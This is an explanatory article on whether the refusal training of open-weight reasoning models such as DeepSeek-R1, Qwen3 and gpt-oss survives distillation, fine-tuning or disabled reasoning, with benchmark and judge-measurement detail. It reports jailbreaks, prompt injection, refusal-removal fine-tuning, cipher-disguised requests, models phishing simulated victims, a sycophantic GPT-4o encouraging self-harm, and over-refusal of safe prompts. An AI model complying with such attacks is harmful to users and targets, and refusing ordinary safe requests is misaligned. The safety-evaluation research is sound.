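# How Much Safety Training Survives When Open-Weight Reasoning Models Are Distilled, Fine-Tuned or Run Without Their Reasoning

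## Open-weight reasoning models and the safety training they start with

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, is both, as are later models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and others. Developers commonly train such models to refuse harmful requests, such as help with fraud or weapons, before releasing them. Other people then train the models further, use them to train smaller ones, or switch the reasoning off to save time. How much of the refusal behaviour survives these changes depends partly on how the developer trained the model to refuse.

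The press often loosely calls these models "open source". *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights, which let users download the model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further on new data). Users often don't get the original training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reserves "fully open" for releases that also include the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Outside safety researchers can test a fully open model's behaviour before and after each stage of training, while a typical open-weight release lets them test only the final model.

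### How a reasoning model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Alibaba's Qwen3 models were pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens. The resulting pretrained base model can continue text and has learned much of what the corpus contains on subjects such as chemistry, law and computer intrusion, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions or to refuse any.

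Post-training does that, mainly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with example responses, and training makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Instruction training uses these methods to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Safety training uses the same methods, with example refusals or a score that is lower for unsafe responses.

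Reasoning training is a third use of the same machinery. The supervised version shows the model long worked solutions. For the reinforcement version, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give an unusually bare example called R1-Zero. They took a pretrained base, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and had the model attempt problems with checkable answers, 16 attempts per question. Each attempt earned a reward *r* for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning in the right format. The training signal for attempt *i* was its advantage over the rest of the group:

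$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The reward did not take harm into account. A model can therefore become a capable reasoner without any safety training, and R1-Zero had none after pretraining.

Developers who add reasoning to an existing chat model follow the textbook order of pretraining, then instruction and safety training, then reasoning training, but large developers often use a different order. For the full DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues began with a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, did supervised fine-tuning on a mix of reasoning and other data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.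 The harmlessness score came from a separate model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It covered the whole response, including the reasoning trace, whereas the helpfulness score covered only the final summary. The second round ran for 1,700 steps, and general instruction data entered only in the last 400, so the safety reward came very near the end of the pipeline.

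Qwen3's largest models went through four training stages: fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems, fine-tuning on examples with and without a reasoning trace, and more reinforcement learning on over 20 kinds of task. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists five abilities that the last stage targets, including following instructions, matching human preferences and using tools. The list doesn't mention safety, so outsiders can't easily tell which stage taught Qwen3 to refuse.

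The starting model, the exact checkpoint from which someone begins the next round of training, reflects all this history. It may be a chat assistant with thorough safety training or a pretrained base model with none. If two models have weak refusals after later training, one may have lost the behaviour while the other never had it.

### What safety training changes and what it leaves in place

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Safety training shifts those probabilities so that the model's response to a harmful request is likely to open with a refusal rather than with help. Researchers usually measure the result as the share of harmful requests that still get an unsafe response. Training can also overshoot and make the model refuse harmless requests that merely look alarming, which is called over-refusal.

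Safety training leaves most of a model's underlying knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that removing or substantially changing it afterwards is difficult. A model that declines to explain how a toxin works may still have the relevant biochemistry in its weights, and may use it to answer an exam question. This is the basic reason to doubt that refusals are permanent. Later training only has to make the model likely to answer again, which is much easier than teaching it the subject.

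A developer who wants to limit what a model knows has to start earlier, with the training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents the company's two open-weight reasoning models, describes filtering harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity material, out of the pretraining text. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI took a related step, cutting hacking data before it released the model's weights. Missing knowledge is a different safeguard from refusal, and a model can have either without the other. Anyone who wants the missing material has to find it and supply it to the model.

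### Refusals learned from examples and from a written policy

Most safety training uses labelled examples. Human or automated judges compare sample responses with a safety policy, and the model trains on their verdicts but not on the policy's text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) likens this to reverse engineering, because the model has to infer the rules from many examples and may do so poorly near the border between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

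Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's alternative for reasoning models. It teaches the model the wording of the policy and trains it to reason about that wording in its trace before it answers. The training goes as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Its researchers place the relevant part of the safety policy in front of each of a set of prompts, and the model writes traces and answers that refer to the policy. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out the poor ones.
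3. The researchers delete the policy text from the examples and fine-tune the model on what remains. The model now has to produce the relevant rule from its own weights.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the policy-reading model supplying part of the reward.

People write the policy but don't have to write or label the traces and answers. OpenAI prints a sample trace from o1, one of its closed reasoning models. The user asked, in a simple letter-substitution code, how to take website payments that the police could not trace. In the trace, o1 decodes the question, matches it to a rule against facilitating wrongdoing, notes that the coding looks like an attempt to get around the policy, and then refuses.

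A model trained with deliberative alignment normally reasons about whether a safety rule applies before it refuses, whereas a model that learned refusals from examples can refuse from the first word of its answer. The argument for deliberative alignment is that a stated rule should generalise better to disguised or unfamiliar requests than a pattern learned from old ones. But the method also places part of the safeguard in the reasoning trace, which further reasoning training changes and which some models let the user turn off. This matters for open-weight models because OpenAI also used deliberative alignment to teach the gpt-oss models to refuse requests and resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

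### Why a developer cannot recall the weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers has safeguards outside the model. Anthropic, for example, screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an article in MIT Technology Review. Downloaded models have no such screening. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but it is a separate program that runs only if the user chooses to run it. Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

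Open-weight models cannot be recalled, for a similar reason. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work and people could keep sharing them. OpenAI warns in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. A licence can forbid such uses but cannot technically prevent them.

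A hosted service and its downloadable weights can differ in safety. Guo and colleagues assess DeepSeek-R1 both alone and with DeepSeek's risk control system. The download includes only the model, and they warn that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's protections.

### What people do with the weights

One common use is distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. For example, a company that wants a mathematics tutor to run on a school laptop can have a large reasoning model solve many thousands of problems, then train a small model on the traces and answers. DeepSeek distilled R1 this way and published the resulting students. Alibaba made six of its smaller Qwen3 models in two steps. Each student first trained on finished responses from larger models. It then generated its own responses and was trained to match the teacher's token probabilities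 on them by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says this took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process, which helps explain why distillation is popular. In ordinary distillation, the student trains only on the outputs that somebody chose to collect, and a collection of mathematics solutions may contain no refusals.

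Fine-tuning by third parties is a broader category than distillation, which is usually fine-tuning on data written by another model. People's Daily reports that BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built a model for its factories by adding manufacturing expertise and production-line data to domestic open models. AI Singapore worked with Alibaba on a version of Qwen for the languages of Southeast Asia. Neither project was about safety, and most fine-tuning probably isn't either. But some people retrain a model specifically to stop it refusing, which is called refusal removal.

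The remaining change, turning off the reasoning, doesn't alter the weights. An operator might do this for a customer-service assistant that tells people when a shop opens, because such answers don't need a page of reasoning and generating one adds delay and expense. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes a Qwen3 setting that inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the response, after which the model has learned to answer directly. The largest Qwen3 models learned to answer with and without reasoning by fine-tuning on a mix of both kinds of example, and the smaller ones learned to do so through distillation.

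Not every model family has a switch that turns reasoning off. The gpt-oss models offer low, medium and high reasoning settings, which change the average length of the trace without removing it. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes as separate Think and Instruct models, which share a pretrained base but went through different post-training. Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off isolates the effect of the trace, while comparing Olmo 3 Think with Olmo 3 Instruct also includes the effects of their other training differences.

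### The main model families

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and comes with much smaller distilled models. Casper and colleagues credit its release with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Qwen3, released in April 2025, ranges from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and the smaller one fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. Olmo 3, also from 2025, has 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions and is the only fully open model in the group.

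These are no longer the newest releases. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a survey of open models dated 20 October 2026, Brand and Lambert (2026) picked out DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, Beam 1.0 from the American company Reflection, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the top open model in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August.

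The Kimi family, from Moonshot AI, has advanced the most since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on the company's paid service on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported by 5 November that the weights were out. The model supports three reasoning levels. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that Artificial Analysis scored it above every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 on launch day. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 130 times as many as the smaller gpt-oss model has. Few outside groups can afford to retrain a model that large even once, and controlled experiments require repeated runs under varied conditions, so they are much easier to do on the smaller models of 2025.

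## Measuring how much safety survives

To measure how much safety a model has lost, researchers give it the same harmful requests before and after a change and compare how often it complies. They need a set of prompts, one or more responses to each, a judge (usually another language model) that labels each response safe or unsafe, and a rule for turning the labels into a rate. If a model gives unsafe responses to 88 of 440 requests, its unsafe rate is 20%. Many papers call this figure the attack success rate, even when some of the prompts are plain questions. Choices at each step can change the rate substantially even if the model stays the same.

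### The prompts

Researchers often take their prompts from a public benchmark. Four common ones are:

- StrongREJECT, in which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, offer 313 prompts in six categories, all of which the leading models of the time refused.
- SORRY-Bench, in which Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) offer 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and 20 rewordings of every request.
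- HarmBench, in which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) list 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone and 110 with an image.
- AILuminate, in which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) cover 12 kinds of hazard for the industry body MLCommons and convert the results into a grade from Poor to Excellent.

Some prompt sets label harmless requests as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked through 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering these requests raises a model's unsafe rate, even though it doesn't make the model unsafe in any useful sense.

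A model could also score a perfect 0% on a harmful-prompt benchmark by refusing everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) checks for this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a set of 580 safe and unsafe prompts and a separate test that uses longer conversations. Without such tests, it is hard to tell whether a method restores safety or makes the model refuse more of everything.

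### Responses and judges

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. If it complies with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one unsafe response in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

For *p* = 1%, that chance is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) saw the effect in an older Llama 2 model. With one response to each of 50 plain requests, none of their three judging methods found anything unsafe. With 100 responses to each request, half of the requests counted as successes even by their strictest reading, although some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic. A rate that counts a request as a success if any of many attempts succeeds therefore can't be compared with a rate from single responses. Averaging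 over the attempts avoids the problem, because extra samples then reduce the noise without raising the expected rate.

The simplest judge is a keyword search, which counts a response as unsafe if it lacks stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". It takes little compute but is often badly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested requests translated into less common languages and measured a success rate of 96.0% with keyword matching, but only 2.7% with a language model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. They read one model's responses and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

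StrongREJECT's own judge is a language model that decides whether the response refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The StrongREJECT judge rates the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 1, giving 0 to both refusals and willing answers with no useful content. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On average, keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01.

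SORRY-Bench uses a yes-or-no label instead. A response counts as fulfilling the request if it contains substantial content that directly helps, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human labels and found that a small model trained on such labels matched human judgments over 80% of the time. That is accurate enough for scoring thousands of responses, but the errors could be as large as many of the differences researchers want to detect.

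### Scoring the trace and the answer

A reasoning model adds a complication, because harmful text can appear in the trace even if the final answer refuses. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the trace. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use three scoring rules:

- **Ans** judges the final answer alone.
- **Any** judges the trace and the answer separately, and counts the response as unsafe if either is.
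- **Full** gives the judge the whole output at once and asks for one label.

Suppose a user asks for an email that would trick a colleague into revealing a password, and the model writes a 5,500-character trace that includes a convincing 400-character draft. The model then notes that sending the email would be fraud, and ends with a 1,000-character answer that declines the request and explains how to report phishing. This response counts as safe under Ans but unsafe under Any, because the draft is usable.

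Full should also label it unsafe if the judge's input includes the draft. But the judging code that Latif and colleagues describe shortens any text over 6,000 characters to its first 4,000 and last 2,000. The trace alone fits within that limit, while the complete response is 6,500 characters long. If the draft begins at character 4,050, it falls in the 500 characters that the code removes, and Full returns "safe".

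Full and Ans can also conflict in the other direction. Latif and colleagues used a judge to label 1,600 responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight reasoning model. In 41 of them, the judge labeled the answer unsafe but the complete response safe, even though a response that contains an unsafe answer should also be unsafe. These contradictions occur because the two labels come from separate calls to an imperfect judge.

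Ans is a reasonable choice for a product that hides the trace, but Any fits published weights better. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, effectively use the Any rule and take the majority of nine judgments to reduce the effect of the judge's randomness. Any gives a model a second way to fail when thinking is on, because there is then a trace to judge as well as an answer. Latif and colleagues report both Ans and Any for Qwen3 with thinking on and off, so readers can see whether the answers themselves got worse.

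### A retained fraction

An unsafe rate of 25% after fine-tuning means little without knowing where the model started and what safety training had achieved. One way to put these together is

$$\text{retained fraction}=\frac{U_{\text{base}}-U_{\text{after}}}{U_{\text{base}}-U_{\text{safe}}},$$

where *U* is the unsafe rate of the pretrained base, the altered model ("after") or the safety-trained model it was made from ("safe"). The denominator is the reduction that safety training achieved, and the numerator is how much of that reduction is left. The fraction is this reference's own aid for reading results. It is not a standard measure, and the numbers below are invented.

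| Example | Pretrained base | Safety-trained model | Altered model | Retained fraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60% | 10% | 25% | 0.70 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 25% | 0.25 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 65% | −0.10 |

The rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 10% to 25% in both models A and B. Safety training had lowered A's rate by 50 percentage points, and 35 points of that reduction remain. It had lowered B's rate by only 20 points, of which 5 remain. Model C ended up less safe than its pretrained base, so its fraction is negative. A fraction above 1 would mean that later training made the model safer than it was after the original safety training.

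Small measurement errors can change the fraction a lot when the base and the safety-trained model have similar rates. If those rates are 20% and 10%, an altered model at 15% has a fraction of 0.5, but an error of four points either way would make it 0.1 or 0.9. Errors of that size are realistic, since Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 prompts fix an average score to within about 0.05, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. Results can also differ between runs with the same settings, as when Latif and colleagues ran one checkpoint twice on SORRY-Bench and got 3.0% and 3.9%.

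The pretrained base is also awkward to test. Without chat training, it may ramble where a chat model would comply or refuse, which lowers *U*<sub>base</sub> for reasons unrelated to safety. If a study doesn't test the base, readers have only the before-and-after rates.

### What distorts comparisons

The most basic mistake is to measure a loss of safety from a starting model that had no safety training. Suppose someone distils mathematics solutions into a pretrained base with an unsafe rate of 60%, and the student ends at 58%. The starting model is the base itself, so *U*<sub>safe</sub> equals *U*<sub>base</sub>, the denominator is zero and the retained fraction is undefined. Comparing the student with the chat version of the same base, which has an unsafe rate of 10%, gives a retained fraction of 0.04. That looks like near-total loss from distillation, although the base was already unsafe.

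Different judges can give very different unsafe rates for the same model. On SORRY-Bench's 440 plain requests, Latif and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 12.3% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from a general Claude Haiku judge and 28.2% from the benchmark's own judge. The two judges apply different thresholds for what counts as help. Changing the judge can also reverse an effect. For one OLMo 3 model trained by reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained base, a Haiku judge gave a higher rate than for the base (67% against 50%), while a Claude Opus judge gave a lower one (21% against 28%). Across all the checkpoints compared, the judges mostly agreed on rankings, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. The Opus judge declined to score some sensitive material, which was therefore missing from the results.

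Using one judge throughout helps, but it isn't always enough. Let α be the true unsafe rate, TPR the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

They give an example of two systems that both have a true unsafe-response rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, the measured rate averages 46%. If it catches 90% of the second system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, the measured rate averages 60%.

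If a judge has the same true-positive and false-positive rates on all three models in the retained fraction, its errors cancel, because they shift and scale every measured rate in the same way. If the judge's error rates differ between models, the errors no longer cancel. This is a real possibility here, since distillation and reasoning training often change the length and style of responses. The safest check is to have people label a sample of responses from each model.

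Mazeika and colleagues found that, under older keyword-based judging, the number of tokens a model may generate could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes the limit at 512. That limit suits ordinary chat models, but a reasoning model can use all 512 tokens before it begins its answer. If the test then counts the missing answer as safe, models that reason longer will appear safer.

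Latif and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B 1,200 AILuminate prompts and got only 765 final answers, of which 140, or 18.3%, were unsafe. Counting the other 435 responses as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, even though the model would have refused no more prompts. Most of the unfinished responses were stuck repeating themselves, with a median length of about 58,000 characters. The setup always chose the most probable next token, which seems to have caused the repetition. In a separate test with random sampling and a smaller token limit, the same model produced an answer 97% of the time. A study that scores only final answers should therefore report how many there were.

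Combining plain and disguised requests in one score can hide which kind a model has become more willing to answer. SORRY-Bench keeps its 440 plain requests separate from the reworded versions. In tests by Latif and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct complied with 13.1% of the plain requests and 91.5% under the most effective rewording. Li and colleagues average over five datasets, some of which include disguised requests, and take the highest rate from several attack conditions. This is useful for estimating the worst case, but it can't show whether a fine-tuned model still refuses plain requests.

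Plain requests can also mislead, because the benchmark prompts are public and a model may have learned in training to refuse those exact words. Rewording the prompts reduces this problem. But if the rewording is a code or cipher, a model may have a low unsafe rate only because it couldn't decode the request. A better reasoner might then seem to have lost safety only because it could decode the request and comply.

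### Why refusal doesn't measure dangerous capability

A refusal test measures whether a model is willing to help, not how much harm its help could do. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. This makes the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but a model that answers every question may give a criminal little that a search engine wouldn't. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues tried to include more tasks that would be hard to complete with a search engine, mainly by attaching specific documents or images to the request. HarmBench's success rate still measures only how often the model carried out the behaviour, without estimating the resulting damage.

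Measuring dangerous capability requires difficult tasks in the relevant field, such as finding the fault in a laboratory procedure, and a comparison with what people can do without the model. Refusals interfere with this test because they hide what the model can do. A small distilled model might comply with every request but give vague or mistaken answers, while a much larger one refuses nearly everything but could give expert answers after further fine-tuning. The larger model could be more dangerous to release despite its far lower unsafe rate.

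Scores that include answer quality combine a model's willingness to help with its ability to help. Suppose a model refuses half of the StrongREJECT prompts and its answers to the rest average 0.4, for an overall score of 0.2. After reasoning training, it refuses the same half, but its other answers are clearer and more detailed and now average 0.8. The overall score doubles to 0.4, although the model is no more willing to help. The increase matters for misuse risk, but it reflects greater capability, and readers need the refusal rate as well as the score to see that the model still refuses as often.

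## Distilling reasoning traces into smaller models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from R1, and many studies of distillation and safety have tested them. The evidence supports the usual conclusion, that distillation degrades safety, for only one of the six. That model, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, could refuse harmful requests before distillation and complied with more of them afterwards on most tests. The other five also refuse weakly, but mostly because they started from pretrained bases that had not been through safety training.

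### How DeepSeek made the students

The process started with a large set of problems whose answers could be checked. The teacher attempted each problem several times, writing a trace and an answer each time. A rule, or DeepSeek's chat model V3 acting as a judge, compared each answer with the correct one, and DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company also dropped traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because they were hard to read. These filters checked for correctness and readability, but not for harmful content.

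The student then trains on what is left. It sees a problem *x* and learns to reproduce the teacher's text *y*, which is the trace followed by the answer, one token at a time. The standard loss for this kind of training is cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to the teacher's next token *y<sub>t</sub>*, given the problem and all the teacher's earlier tokens. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

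The distillation loss has no term for safety and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used on R1 does include a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. A student that already refuses harmful requests will keep refusing them after distillation only if the training examples include refusals or if learning the other material happens not to change that behaviour.

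DeepSeek's training set had 804,745 examples. About half were mathematics and a quarter were code, with small amounts of science and logic. The remaining 177,812 were general examples such as creative writing, factual questions, role-play and translation. These make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because they are much shorter than the reasoning examples. DeepSeek doesn't list refusals as a category, but the general examples may include some, because DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for them and V3 refuses many harmful requests.

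The students also missed the part of R1's training that dealt most directly with harm. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 and the students on the same examples, then gave only R1 a second round of reinforcement learning, with a reward for harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1* says in one place that R1 generated the examples, but its detailed account says the reasoning traces came from an earlier checkpoint, saved after the first round of reinforcement learning. Because the students had no reinforcement learning of their own, their safety training is closer to that of an unfinished R1 than to that of the released model.

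### Where each student started

*DeepSeek-R1* names the starting model for each student:

| Student | Starting model | Kind of starting model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pretrained base, specialised in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pretrained base, specialised in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Pretrained base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Pretrained base |
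| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat model with safety training |

DeepSeek's table calls all six starting models "base models", including the last, which is a finished chat assistant. Other papers use "base" for whatever model a student started from, or for the chat model of the same family and size. These can be three different checkpoints, so a reader may misunderstand which model a distilled one is being compared with when a paper calls it "less safe than its base".

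DeepSeek tested the students on five mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Its safety report covers V3 and R1 but not the students, so outside researchers had to assess the students' safety. Even the finished R1 was only moderately safe. Without the external filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, compared with 17.6% for V3.

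### The student that had safety training to lose

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter student with Llama-3.3-70B, the model it started from, and also tested V3, R1 and o3-mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI. Their largest test set, AIR-Bench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. Three others cover computer crime: 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 attempts to make the model misuse a code interpreter, and 200 conversations in which the model is told to phish a simulated victim. The other two contain 810 jailbreak prompts and 251 prompt injections, respectively. Prompt injections are instructions planted in a model's input to override the ones it should follow. GPT-4o judged the final answers on the harmful-request benchmarks.

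The table shows the share of unsafe responses or successful attacks, in percent.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | Its R1 student | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIR-Bench | 47.1 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 48.4 | 29.9 |
| Cyberattack help | 72.9 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 19.1 |
| Code interpreter | 29.6 | 56.8 | 17.8 | 50.4 | 4.6 |
| Phishing | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
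| Jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
| Prompt injection | 25.1 | 39.0 | 34.3 | 40.2 | 15.5 |

The student was less safe than Llama-3.3 on five of the six tests, but the size of the drop varied a lot. On the code interpreter test, the unsafe rate nearly doubled. On cyberattack help, the difference was about 18 requests out of 377, which could be chance. On phishing, Llama-3.3 already attacked the simulated victim in 96% of conversations, which left little room for the student to do worse.

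The retained fraction from the previous section would show how much of Llama's safety training survived, but calculating it requires the unsafe rate of Llama's pretrained base. Zhou and colleagues didn't test that base, though their results still set an upper limit. When a model has become less safe, a more unsafe base gives a larger fraction, so a base that was 100% unsafe gives the maximum values of 0.87 on AIR-Bench, 0.82 on cyberattack help and 0.61 with the code interpreter. The true values are probably lower. For example, if the base were 80% unsafe on both AIR-Bench and the code interpreter test, the fractions would be 0.79 and 0.46. On these tests the student lost a substantial part of its safety training, but not all of it.

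The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Within AIR-Bench, the student did more than 20 points worse than Llama-3.3 on categories such as security risks, but 11 points better on hate and toxicity. The student also did not become more willing to answer every kind of prompt. It fully answered 94.8% of the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, five fewer prompts than Llama-3.3, which answered 96.8%. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, for example, the student replied that it had no access to internal company information.

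Jailbreaks are the clear exception, succeeding 74.6% of the time against the student and 82.1% against Llama-3.3. This contradicts the statement in Zhou and colleagues' discussion that the student did worse in all the safety tests. They attribute the reasoning models' lower rates to the fact that these models sometimes identify the danger while reasoning and then give a safer answer.

That advantage depends on ignoring the trace. The same judge rated only 15.3% of the student's traces on the jailbreak prompts safe. Under the Any rule, which suits downloaded models better, the student would therefore have an unsafe rate of at least 84.7%, slightly above that of Llama-3.3, which writes no trace. The student no longer shows an improvement over Llama-3.3, though the gap is too small to say that it is worse.

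In a Huawei study of 32 open models, Li and colleagues found a much larger drop. They tested each model on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, adding text to the end of each request to nudge the model towards complying. The attack worked on 7.9% of requests against a Llama 70B chat model and 58.6% against DeepSeek's 70B student, so the retained fraction is at most 0.45.

This number is hard to compare with the others for two reasons. Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for comparison, whereas DeepSeek started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two versions. They also counted unsafe reasoning traces, and the chat model writes no traces. Neither problem seems likely to explain a 50-point gap alone. Most of the results of Zhou and colleagues, who used the right starting model and judged only the answers, also show a loss of safety.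 The student probably did become less safe, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

### R1, V3 and o3-mini are not before-and-after comparisons

DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same pretrained base with different post-training. Because R1 wasn't made from V3, their columns in the table aren't another case of reasoning training eroding a model's safety. R1 did worse than V3 with the code interpreter and better on AIR-Bench.

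Whether R1 or V3 is easier to jailbreak depends on the test. Zhou and colleagues found R1 somewhat harder to jailbreak than V3, at 73.9% compared with 84.6%. DeepSeek found the opposite when it combined its own test questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. *DeepSeek-R1* reports unsafe rates of 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3, again without the external filter. The two tests used different prompts and scoring instructions. A single jailbreak benchmark is weak evidence about which of two models is safer in general.

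The gap between o3-mini and the open models is more consistent, and it is very large on phishing. This shows that a reasoning model can refuse most of these requests, but not how much safety the open models lost. o3-mini has a different, undisclosed starting point, and Zhou and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know all of its safety mechanisms.

### Students that began without safety training

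In a June 2026 audit, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, comparing reasoning models with what they call matched instruction-tuned baselines. On harmful prompts designed to get past refusals, the safety score, or the share of prompts on which the attack failed, was 80% for the chat models and 20% for the distilled students. The score covers final answers only.

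The distilled students in the audit are DeepSeek's 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen models and its 8B Llama model. DeepSeek started all four from pretrained bases, not from the chat models of the same family and size that they are compared with in the audit. The match is looser still for the smallest student, because its comparison model is the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, while DeepSeek started from a base specialised in mathematics.

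The fall from 80% to 20% therefore comes from developers training related pretrained models differently, not from a loss of safety during distillation. Alibaba and Meta taught their models to refuse, while DeepSeek taught its students mainly to solve problems. The retained fraction is undefined for these students.

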